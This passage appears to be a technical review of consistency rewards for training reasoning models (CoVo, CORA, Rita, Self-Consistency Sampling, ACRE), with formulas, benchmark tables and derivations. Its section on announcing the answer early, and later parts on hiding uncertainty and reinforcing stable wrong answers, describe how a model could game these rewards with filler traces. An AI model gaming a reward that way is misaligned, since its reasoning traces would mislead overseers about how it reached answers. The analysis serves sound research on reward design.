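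The invented sequence from earlier, C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D, D, D, D, has ten steps. CoVo would omit the state after the last step, leaving ten states. The final answer, D, is the nearest answer at five of them, so consistency is 0.5. The last state at which another answer is nearest is s_4, so volatility is 0.4.

The simpler version of the reward is consistency minus volatility, averaged over all traces with the same final answer. The preferred version treats each trace as an arrow whose length is its consistency, C_i, and whose angle in radians is its volatility, V_i. For G traces with the same answer, the reward is the length of the summed arrows divided by G:

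r = (1/G) √[(Σ C_i cos V_i)² + (Σ C_i sin V_i)²]

This is meant to make the reward less sensitive to outliers, but volatility hardly matters in this version. An arrow's length does not depend on its angle, so when only one trace gives an answer, the reward is its consistency. Volatility also has no effect when it is equal for all the traces in a group. For given consistencies, even the largest possible differences in volatility can lower the reward by only about 12%. In practice, CoVo mainly rewards traces that favour their final answer from early on. It also adds a bonus for less predictable steps, to keep the model exploring.

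The assumption is that correct traces move towards their answer early and stay there, while incorrect ones shift between answers. On MMLU, average consistency was 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones. On CommonsenseQA, it was 0.89 and 0.27. These large gaps may partly reflect which answer the model already preferred. If a model gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, A will usually be nearest at the start, and a trace that ends in B will have to move away from it. That trace will look unstable whether or not B is correct. An average over questions that the model usually gets right would therefore show the published pattern even if consistency reflected only the model's existing preference.

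A reward based on majority voting is the most useful comparison, because it also needs no answer key but ignores everything before the final answer. Averaging the seven published benchmark scores gives:

| Model | Before training (%) | GRPO with correct answers (%) | Majority-vote reward (%) | CoVo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 41.8 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.8 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 55.0 |
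| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 | 63.7 | 63.5 | 64.0 |

CoVo performs as well as training with correct answers, although it doesn't use them. But the majority-vote reward does almost as well, so tracking intermediate states adds only 0.3 to 0.6 points. For the two Qwen models, most of that difference comes from AMC-23, where CoVo's 2.5-point lead amounts to one problem out of 40.

Zhang and colleagues argue that CoVo also makes training more stable. In their training runs, it continued to identify correct responses more reliably than a majority-vote reward, which can teach a model to give the same wrong answer every time. They also prove a bound on how quickly CoVo improves the true reward, but they assume that it ranks the better answer first and rarely mistakes an incorrect trace for a correct one. The main question about the method is whether these assumptions hold.

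The extra computation is modest because the model reads candidate answers without generating more text. For Qwen2.5-7B, scoring one trace means processing about 16,000 tokens, which takes 4.5 seconds, about as long as generating 390 tokens.

### CORA: a trained judge of agreement

CORA (Consistency-Oriented Reasoning Alignment) uses a separate classifier, ModernBERT-large, to estimate the probability that a trace supports its answer. The consistency reward is

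r_cons = λ · P(consistent | q, r, a)

where λ sets its weight. The assumption is that the classifier can recognize support from the text alone. Cao and colleagues built a set of about 90,000 examples from the responses labelled by GPT-5, trained the classifier on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. It agreed with GPT-5 on 97% of puzzle responses, 89% of spatial ones and 81% of mathematical ones. It missed about a quarter of the inconsistent mathematical responses.

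A second part of the method prevents agreement from overwhelming correctness, as it can under plain GRPO when all the answers are correct. Instead of adding the two rewards first, CORA standardizes them separately within each group and then combines them:

A = α(r_task − mean)/SD + β(r_cons − mean)/SD

Here r_task covers correctness and format. The mathematics and puzzle experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-7B used α = 1 and β = 0.5. With these values, consistency has at most a fixed, smaller influence when the correctness rewards are all equal. For spatial questions, β was only 0.05.

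Separate standardization makes λ cancel out, just as c did in the GRPO example for Self-Consistency Sampling. Cao and colleagues gradually reduce λ in some runs so that consistency matters less later in training. If the formula is taken literally, this reduction has almost no effect until λ falls below 0.05 and the reward switches off. That would happen after about 790 steps in the mathematics runs. In the spatial runs, the reward would be active for only about 100 steps.

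The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B show both the benefit of the method and the danger of rewarding agreement too strongly. These are averages of the five published benchmark scores:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Inconsistent responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 53.2 | 12.5 |
| Consistency reward simply added | 52.9 | 3.2 |
| CORA | 54.6 | 5.6 |

Adding the reward directly removed most of the inconsistency, but accuracy was slightly lower than with plain GRPO. CORA was less consistent than this direct approach but more accurate. Across four models and five benchmarks, it raised accuracy in 15 of 20 cases and reduced inconsistency in 17. The three cases where inconsistency did not fall were all in the two smaller models. In one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MathVista, inconsistency rose from 10.1% to 15.1%, although accuracy also rose.

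The added agreement was often between a trace and a wrong answer. On MathVision, consistent and correct responses rose from 9.1% to 15.5% of all responses, while consistent but wrong ones rose from 30.2% to 53.8%. This breakdown classes 60.7% of the plain model's responses as inconsistent, far more than the 15.8% in the main results, probably because it includes responses with no identifiable conclusion or answer. If so, some of CORA's improvement on this benchmark comes from finishing more responses.

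Training also depends on the judge accepting the right responses. When Cao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for spatial training, inconsistency fell to 6.0%, compared with 7.4% for CORA, but accuracy was 2.9 points lower and more responses were consistent but wrong.

One of their examples shows how a trace can become consistent with the answer without becoming much better. The models had to say whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera. The plain model wrote that the cone looked smaller, concluded that the trailer was closer, and then correctly answered "traffic cone". The CORA-trained model made nearly the same observations but concluded that the cone was closer, which matched its answer. Its reasoning from the observations to that conclusion was hardly more convincing than the plain model's.

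CORA's classifier is small enough to run on every rollout, so training doesn't need a large judge for each response. The main extra work comes earlier, in labelling the examples with GPT-5 and training the classifier. Cao and colleagues do not report how much time the classifier adds to reinforcement learning.

### Rita: the probability of the correct answer

Because a trace can make a wrong answer very probable, as *The Cost of Reasoning* found, Rita (Reinforcing Thinking–Answer consistency) replaces the model's answer with the correct one and measures its probability after the same trace:

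R_think = (1/L) Σ_t p(a*_t | x, r, a*_1, …, a*_{t−1})

Here x is the image and request, r is the trace, and a* is the reference answer, which has L tokens. The assumption is that a better trace makes the reference answer more probable. A trace that confidently supports the wrong object should score poorly, no matter how well it matches the model's own answer.

Rita also multiplies this score by the accuracy of the predicted box:

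R_cons = (IoU − 0.1) · R_think

Sun and colleagues describe this as penalizing a response when the trace supports the correct object but the box misses it. The full reward adds R_think, R_cons, the IoU and a format reward with equal weights, so R_think and R_cons combine to R_think(0.9 + IoU). A trace that better supports the reference answer therefore always receives a higher reward, even if the box misses completely. The product adds a bonus when a good trace comes with a good box.

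The penalty has a real effect only when R_cons is used without R_think. Better traces then lose reward whenever the overlap is below 0.1. This may explain why R_cons alone slightly lowered performance. On requests involving an object's typical use, the share of responses with the correct object name was:

| Rewards for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, besides format | Correct object name (%) | Correct name and box (%) |
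|---|---|---|
| IoU | 83.7 | 61.4 |
| IoU and R_cons | 83.1 | 61.2 |
| IoU and R_think | 85.1 | 62.3 |
| All three | 86.6 | 63.7 |

Sun and colleagues also tried rewarding the probability of the model's own answer instead of the reference answer. After 100 steps, both versions got about 84% of names correct. By step 500, the own-answer version was at 83.1%, compared with 85.1% for the reference-answer version and 83.7% for training without either probability reward. This supports the claim that rewarding agreement alone doesn't improve reasoning and may slightly harm it.

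The paper's headline gain is larger. Rita raised the share of correct boxes from 60.4% to 65.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 64.5% to 66.6% for the 7-billion-parameter one. But the baselines are the models before reinforcement learning, so these gains also include the effects of the ordinary IoU reward and of selecting useful training examples. The table above better shows what the probability rewards contribute.

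Sun and colleagues call the first measure "thinking accuracy" but calculate it from the object name in the final answer, which is a weakness. The reference answers in the earlier supervised training contain such a name. If Rita uses the same format, R_think directly rewards traces that make the correct name more probable, and the measure rises without anyone checking the reasoning.

Each rollout needs an extra pass through the model to calculate the probabilities, which increases computation and memory use. Sun and colleagues do not say by how much.

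### Announcing the answer early

With all four methods, a model could apparently earn the reward by stating an answer early and repeating it after some filler, a weakness already noted for Self-Consistency Sampling. This is an inference from the reward formulas and evidence that models copy stated answers, not a result from the training experiments.

Suppose that a ten-step trace states its answer in words in the first step, and that the model always repeats it. The rewards for agreement would be roughly:

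| Method | Correct answer announced | Wrong answer announced |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Consistency Sampling, four options | 0.75c (the maximum) | 0.75c (the maximum) |
| ACRE | 1 (the maximum) | 0.3 |
| CoVo | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| CORA | Probably close to the maximum | Probably close to the maximum |
| Rita | High | Low |

ACRE's shuffling of the answer options makes a statement such as "the answer is (C)" unreliable, but "the answer is the red car" remains true in any order.

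CoVo is the most vulnerable to traces that announce their answer early. A trace that works through a calculation and first favours its answer after step eight has a consistency of only 0.2, compared with at least 0.9 for a trace that announces its answer early. If two traces announced the same wrong answer and two others calculated the correct one, CoVo would give the wrong answer the higher reward. The incentive to announce is weakened somewhat because all traces with the same final answer receive the same consistency reward, so a trace that announces the answer does not directly outscore a careful trace that reaches it too.

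CORA's weakness comes from its labels. Cao and colleagues define a response as inconsistent if its trace gives no substantive evidence for the answer. But when they have GPT-5 label responses, they ask it only for the trace's conclusion, the final answer and whether the two match. Under those instructions, a trace consisting only of "The answer is B" would be consistent with the answer B. The classifier trained on these labels would probably accept it too.

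The designers' main protection against announced guesses is the outcome reward, which is lower when the guess is wrong. How well this works depends on the weights. Suppose careful traces reach the correct answer 70% of the time and announced guesses are correct half the time. Under ACRE, careful traces earn an average of 1.49 if they also return the same answer after shuffling, while guesses earn 1.15. Under Self-Consistency Sampling, if 70% of continuations from careful traces are correct, the averages are about 0.7 + 0.49c for careful traces and 0.5 + 0.75c for guesses, where c is the weight on the consistency reward. Guessing earns more if c, which the paper does not report, is above about 0.77.

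When the model can answer a question correctly at once, the outcome reward does not discourage it from simply announcing the answer in the trace, because doing so loses no accuracy. A reader then cannot learn from the trace how the model reached the answer. ACRE also gives correct responses a bonus of 0.2 if they are between 320 and 512 tokens long, which discourages a one-sentence trace but not an announcement followed by several hundred tokens of filler.

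Scoring against a reference answer, as in Rita, prevents a model from earning a high score by agreeing with its own mistake. It does not distinguish a trace that guesses correctly from one that derives the answer, because both make the reference answer probable. A trained judge could distinguish them if its training labels required evidence as well as a matching conclusion. GPT-5 would then have to assess the argument itself, which is harder than comparing two answers.

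None of the papers on these four methods tracks where traces first state their answer as training proceeds. A direct test would be to save the model at regular intervals, find where each trace first states its answer, and compare training with and without the consistency reward. Training without the reward is an essential control because a model may state its answers earlier just from getting better at the task. The test would also need questions that the model cannot answer without reasoning.

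For computer code, a trainer can check the steps themselves. In *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what a program returns. The model divides the program into blocks and writes down the values of the variables after each one. A checker compares these with the values from running the program. Blocks after the first error receive no reward, and the model receives the reward for a correct final answer only if every block is correct.

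An early announcement should therefore earn no reward under this method unless the model also gets all the intermediate values right. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the full method, which also changes the training examples and the sampling, averaged 82.6% on three benchmarks, compared with 79.2% for the best competing method. The checker tests the variable values but ignores the written explanation that accompanies each block, so the explanation could still be filler. Qin and colleagues' claim that their reward completely solves the problem of models earning reward through shortcuts is therefore too strong.

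## Hard and ambiguous questions

Consistency rewards are based on the assumption that sound reasoning leads to one answer and faulty reasoning to several. This assumption fails on hard questions because a model can make the same mistake every time. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, returned to wrong answers on AIME almost as often as it returned to correct ones on FrontierScience-Olympiad. A model can also reason well up to the point where its trace is cut off for resampling and still finish with different answers. The assumption also fails on ambiguous questions because sound reasoning can support more than one answer.

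### When every rollout is wrong

Suppose that every rollout for a question is wrong and correctly formatted. They all earn an accuracy reward of 0 and the same format reward, f. If there are N options and the continuations of rollout i give k_i distinct answers, its total reward is

r_i = f + c(N − k_i)/N

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation (SD), which leaves

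A_i = (k̄ − k_i) / SD(k)

where k̄ is the group's mean number of distinct answers. The accuracy reward has cancelled out, and so have f, c and N. Only the consistency of the continuations separates the rollouts, so training favours the most stable wrong answer. This is a derivation from the formulas that Wang and colleagues published for Self-Consistency Sampling (SCS), not a result they report.

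For example, if four wrong rollouts have 1, 2, 2 and 3 distinct answers, GRPO scores them +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, while RLOO scores them +0.33c, 0, 0 and −0.33c.

The reward can also discourage the traces closest to a solution. Suppose the correct option is A, but the model usually answers B. If a trace repeats this mistake, its four continuations might answer B, B, B, B. If the model starts to question the mistake in another trace, the continuations might answer B, A, B, B. The second trace gives the model a better chance of finding the correct answer, but its continuations give two distinct answers instead of one, so training makes that trace less likely.

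Groups in which every rollout is wrong come mostly from systematic mistakes rather than guessing. Wang and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per question with GRPO and RLOO. If a model guesses blindly among four options, the chance that all 16 are wrong is 0.75¹⁶, or about 1%. If it strongly prefers a wrong option and chooses the correct one only 5% of the time, the chance is 44%.

The problem is much smaller with REINFORCE++, for which Wang and colleagues list only one rollout per question. Normalization then compares rollouts for different questions, so the accuracy reward doesn't cancel out. Suppose 60% of the answers in a batch are correct and the average consistency reward is 0.65c. A wrong answer with perfect agreement scores above average only if 0.75c > 0.6 + 0.65c, which means c > 6.

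### When some rollouts are correct

If a group contains both correct and wrong answers, the accuracy reward counts again, and the outcome depends on c. With four options, a correct trace whose continuations give k distinct answers earns 1 + c(4 − k)/4. A wrong trace with perfect agreement earns 3c/4. The wrong trace therefore earns more when

c > 4/(k − 1)

This is also a derivation, and it assumes equal format rewards. If the reward is left undivided, as c(N − |A|), the threshold falls to 1/(k − 1).

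| Distinct answers from the correct trace | Threshold for c, divided by N | Threshold for c, not divided |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

Wang and colleagues do not state c for their training data either, so it is unclear whether their experiments crossed any of these thresholds.

Under GRPO, the scores reverse abruptly when c crosses a threshold. Suppose one rollout is correct with three distinct answers, and three are wrong with perfect agreement. At c = 1.9, the correct rollout gets a reward of 1.475 and the wrong ones get 1.425 each, so GRPO scores the correct one +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. At c = 2.1, the rewards are 1.525 for the correct rollout and 1.575 for each wrong one, and the scores become −1.73 and +0.58.

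A correct trace is most likely to lead to several different answers when the question is hard. Even complete, correct traces led to an average of 1.1 different options on MathVision and MMMU.

The published results show no collapse on MathVision, the hardest of the six benchmarks, and little benefit. SCS raised accuracy there by 0.3 points with GRPO and 0.6 with REINFORCE++, and lowered it by 0.8 with REINFORCE++-baseline. The gain was 3.6 points with RLOO, but RLOO's run without SCS was unusually weak. MathVision was not part of the training data, so these scores don't show what happened to training questions that no rollout answered correctly. A direct test would follow those questions through training and check whether their wrong answers became more stable.

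### Majority votes on hard science questions

Training on agreement is risky if a model's most common answer is often wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measures how often voting hurts by sampling 64 answers per question from each of two small models on all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. A question "backfires" if a majority vote over 64 answers is less accurate than a single answer.

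| Model | Questions that backfire | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, 64 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average. If a model gives the correct answer 35% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote over many answers is almost never right. Voting helps when the correct answer is the most common one. The largest gain on one question was 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama, while the largest losses were 47 and 46 points, respectively.

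The backfire rates mainly show that small models usually get these questions wrong. With 64 votes, Qwen was wrong about 63% of the time and Llama about 69%. Almost any question counts as backfiring if the vote is usually wrong and a single answer is sometimes right, and a drop in accuracy from 2% to 0% counts as much as a drop from 47% to 0%.

Agreement among samples didn't reliably identify the questions where the vote was right, which is the main problem for training. Among the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was correct 52.5% of the time. Llama's was correct 28.6% of the time, less often than on its low-agreement questions. Bahuguna also tried accepting an answer when at least six of eight samples agreed and taking a 64-sample vote otherwise. This saved samples, but accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of always using 64. Bahuguna has no explanation for why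 agreement is an unreliable guide to correctness in these tests.

These votes measure self-consistency. A second experiment with Qwen examines the link between one trace and its answer more directly. Bahuguna compared the probabilities of the chosen letter and the next-best letter at the point where the model wrote its answer. Even when a response disagreed with the model's most common answer to that question, the chosen letter was typically at least 700 million times as probable as the next-best letter.

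Different traces led to different answers, but if the model kept a trace and regenerated only the answer letter, it would almost always choose the same letter again. Among responses to the same question, correct answers were no more likely than wrong ones to have a large gap in probability, so regenerating the letter would be of little help in deciding which response to trust. The letter may simply repeat a conclusion already stated in the trace, and the result comes from one model without specialized training in long reasoning.

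### Confidence that comes from the trace

A model can become more certain of a wrong answer by reasoning about it. In one example in *The Cost of Reasoning*, a vision-language model answered 3 inches both with and without a reasoning trace, when the correct answer was 2. Its confidence rose sharply as the trace moved towards 3 and ended higher than it had been without reasoning.

A trace that raises a model's confidence in a wrong answer is a problem for systems that decline to answer when confidence is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 before reasoning. The system would abstain at that point, but if the trace raises the probability to 0.97, it gives the wrong answer. The risk is greater with images, because a trace can reach a firm conclusion even when the picture is unclear.

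*The Cost of Reasoning* compares several ways of estimating confidence for Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models. When the models reasoned, estimates based on the probability of the answer's tokens became worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, even where accuracy improved. Longer traces tended to go with lower confidence, so trace length doesn't explain this result.

Agreement among ten separately generated responses remained a reliable estimate of confidence and often became more reliable with reasoning. The choice of models and questions may explain why this differs from Bahuguna's results. The vision-language tests included everyday pictures and pet breeds as well as hard problems, while Bahuguna used only graduate-level science questions that small models usually got wrong. Agreement is much more useful when a model's errors vary than when it tends to repeat the same mistake.

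The result does not directly support SCS, because SCS continuations all start from the same partial trace. If that trace has already moved the model towards 3 inches, the continuations may agree for that reason alone.

### Different mistakes with the same answer

Traces that agree on an answer may not share the same reasoning. Ikram and colleagues illustrate this with simulated student errors. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a school mathematics problem and a wrong answer, and asked for 12 traces that reached that answer through a plausible mistake. They removed unrealistic traces, grouped the rest by the underlying misconception, and kept one from each group.

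In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, receives 5 more, uses 3 and ends up with 12. The package held 10 spoons, but the student answered 4. A student could get 4 by subtracting both 5 and 3 from 12. In one trace, Claude instead found the correct answer and then subtracted 6 for no good reason. Ikram and colleagues designed their filter to reject traces like this because they don't represent a real misconception.

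Several uncommon mistakes can add up to a popular wrong answer. Suppose that three different errors each occur 15% of the time and all lead to B, while correct reasoning leads to A 35% of the time. B wins with 45% of the votes, even though correct reasoning is more common than any single error. Each faulty trace may also return B reliably when resampled, so voting and resampling would both favour the wrong answer. The experiment shows that many lines of reasoning can lead to the same wrong answer, but not how often models produce them unprompted, because Claude was given the answer it had to reach.

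The prompt also affects how often a mistake persists. When Ikram and colleagues showed models five examples of continuing a student's faulty reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned the student's answer 51.8% of the time, up from 40.0% without examples. For gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, the rate rose from 50.6% to 60.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 still corrected the answer about 71% of the time.

### Training on a model's own agreement

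Some methods reward agreement without using correct answers. The simplest gives a reward of 1 to rollouts that match the majority answer and 0 to the rest. If the majority is wrong, every update makes the wrong answer more common.

Suppose that a model answers B 50% of the time, the correct answer A 35% of the time, and something else 15% of the time. If each round of training doubles the odds of B and reduces the other answers in proportion, the shares change as follows:

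| Rounds of training | Wrong answer B | Correct answer A | Chance that 16 rollouts include no A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 89% | 8% | 27% |
| 5 | 97% | 2% | 71% |

Once all the rollouts answer B, they receive the same reward and the updates stop. Agreement is at its maximum, but the model no longer produces the correct answer. An outcome reward added at this stage would have little effect on the question, because it can only reinforce a correct answer that the model still produces.

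The same process improves accuracy when the majority is right, which probably explains why CoVo and the majority-vote reward did about as well as training with correct answers. But average scores can hide questions on which the model became more firmly wrong.

Zhang and colleagues found training more stable with CoVo than with a majority-vote reward, but CoVo still cannot verify which answer is correct. If the model moves steadily towards the same wrong answer in most traces, CoVo will reward that answer.

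Training only on questions with high agreement would not have helped Llama-3-8B on GPQA-Diamond, where the majority answer was wrong on 71% of the questions with the highest agreement.

### Questions without one correct answer

A spread of answers to an ambiguous question can be sensible rather than a sign of faulty reasoning, depending on why the question is ambiguous.

Some questions have several acceptable answers. If asked for a prime number between 10 and 20, a model can correctly answer 11, 13, 17 or 19. It may list all four in a sound trace and then pick one at random. Resampling would then return the original choice only a quarter of the time, although every answer is right. Treating all acceptable answers as equivalent when measuring agreement solves this problem.

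Other questions leave out necessary information. "What time is it in the United States when it is noon in London?" has no single answer until someone specifies a place. If the model assumes New York in one continuation and Los Angeles in another, the spread in its answers shows that the question is incomplete. A consistency reward would favour assuming New York every time, which would hide the ambiguity. Asking which city the user means would be better and could be just as consistent, but a multiple-choice format usually doesn't allow it.

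Value judgements are harder, because people may disagree even when they have all the facts. If 60% of people would blame one side in a dispute and 40% the other, a model that always blames the first side represents the disagreement badly. But varying the answer at random isn't always better. A company using a model to screen job applicants would not want identical applications to get different decisions. For many value judgements, the best response explains the disagreement, and a model can give that response every time.

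Traces sometimes leave a choice open even when the question has one correct answer. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, removed the final answers from traces for multiple-choice questions in six languages and had evaluators decide which option the reasoning supported. One problem they found was that some traces ended with more than one option, such as A and D, and no clear preference.

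Suppose a model resumes from such a trace and chooses A or D with equal probability. Four continuations will include both options seven times out of eight, so they give an average of 1.875 distinct answers. With four options, the expected consistency reward is 0.53c. If the model instead picks A or D arbitrarily in the trace and every continuation repeats that choice, the reward is 0.75c. If A and D are equally likely to be marked correct, both traces have the same expected accuracy. The model therefore gets an extra 0.22c for hiding its uncertainty.

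Ovalle and colleagues also used a language model to judge about 66,600 responses. For English questions, the judge chose a different option from the final answer in 0.9% to 3.1% of all responses, depending on the model tested, and in 3.4% to 12.9% of responses with a wrong answer. For Korean questions, the mismatch rate among wrong answers was higher, at 18.0% to 28.1%. Ovalle and colleagues suggest that these mismatches may reflect the models' uncertainty. If so, training that removes them could also remove a useful warning of error.

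These rates probably exclude many traces that end with two options, because Ovalle and colleagues kept only cases in which the judge named a single option. On 24 responses where two human annotators agreed, the judge chose the same answer as they did only 62.5% of the time.

Ovalle and colleagues describe their setting as non-ambiguous and contrast it with a 2024 analysis by Liu and others of steps that contradict each other on ambiguous questions. Resampling experiments provide some evidence on subjective questions, including job-candidate decisions, studied by Macar and colleagues, and personal conflicts, studied by Du and colleagues. These experiments measured which sentences changed a model's answer, but not the effects of consistency training. The training results for SCS, ACRE, CoVo, CORA and Rita all come from scoring responses against a reference answer, so they give no direct evidence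 about questions with several acceptable answers.

An outcome reward can also discourage variety. If the answer key lists A for 60% of similar questions and B for 40%, always answering A earns 0.60 on average, while answering A and B in those proportions earns 0.52. A consistency reward discourages variety further, even when A and B are equally likely to be correct.

### Ways to reduce the harm

One remedy is to let the model abstain. Under an ordinary outcome reward, a guess might earn 1 and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is never worse. If a wrong answer instead costs λ, a model with probability p of being correct should answer only when

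p > λ/(1 + λ)

A system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be correct if λ = 1, and more than 75% likely if λ = 3. If the system decides whether to abstain after responding, the evidence in *The Cost of Reasoning* favours basing that decision on agreement among separate responses rather than on the probability of an answer that follows a trace.

A consistency reward can favor abstaining on questions the model could still learn to answer by trying. Suppose "I don't know" becomes a fifth option with no accuracy reward or penalty. A trace that always leads to abstention receives a consistency reward of 0.8c. A trace that leads to the correct answer 30% of the time, and whose continuations give three distinct answers, receives 0.3 + 0.4c on average. Abstaining therefore receives the higher reward if c is above 0.75. Excluding abstentions from the consistency reward would avoid this.

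Another approach is to have the model state how likely its answer is to be correct and reward it for being accurate about that. If the stated probability is s, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward could be

y − (s − y)²

The expected penalty is smallest when the model's stated confidence s equals its probability p of being correct, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence. A wrong answer scores −0.94 at 97% confidence and −0.09 at 30%. The model can then express uncertainty without giving different answers on different attempts. Scoring still requires a correct answer for comparison. For a value judgement, a trainer could compare the model's stated probabilities with the range of views among people, but would have to decide whose views to include.

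A third option is to apply the consistency reward only to correct rollouts:

r = r_acc[1 + c(N − |A|)/N]

Leaving format aside, every wrong rollout now earns 0 and every correct one earns at least 1, so a stable wrong trace cannot outscore a correct one, whatever the value of c. If all rollouts are wrong, their rewards are equal, so the question no longer pushes the model towards the most stable mistake. Wang and colleagues do not report testing this version.

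The change does not protect against lucky guesses that the model repeats reliably or help the model learn from questions it always gets wrong. For those questions, a trainer could reward the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. In the earlier example, the trace with continuations B, A, B, B would earn more than one with B, B, B, B. ACRE does something similar when it rewards a wrong first answer that becomes correct after the options are shuffled.

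Neither version solves the problem of ambiguous questions whose key lists only one answer. If A and D are both reasonable but the key lists only A, a reward limited to correct rollouts still favours traces that always lead to A over traces that present both answers as reasonable. The trainer has to fix the key, remove the question or allow an answer that explains the ambiguity.
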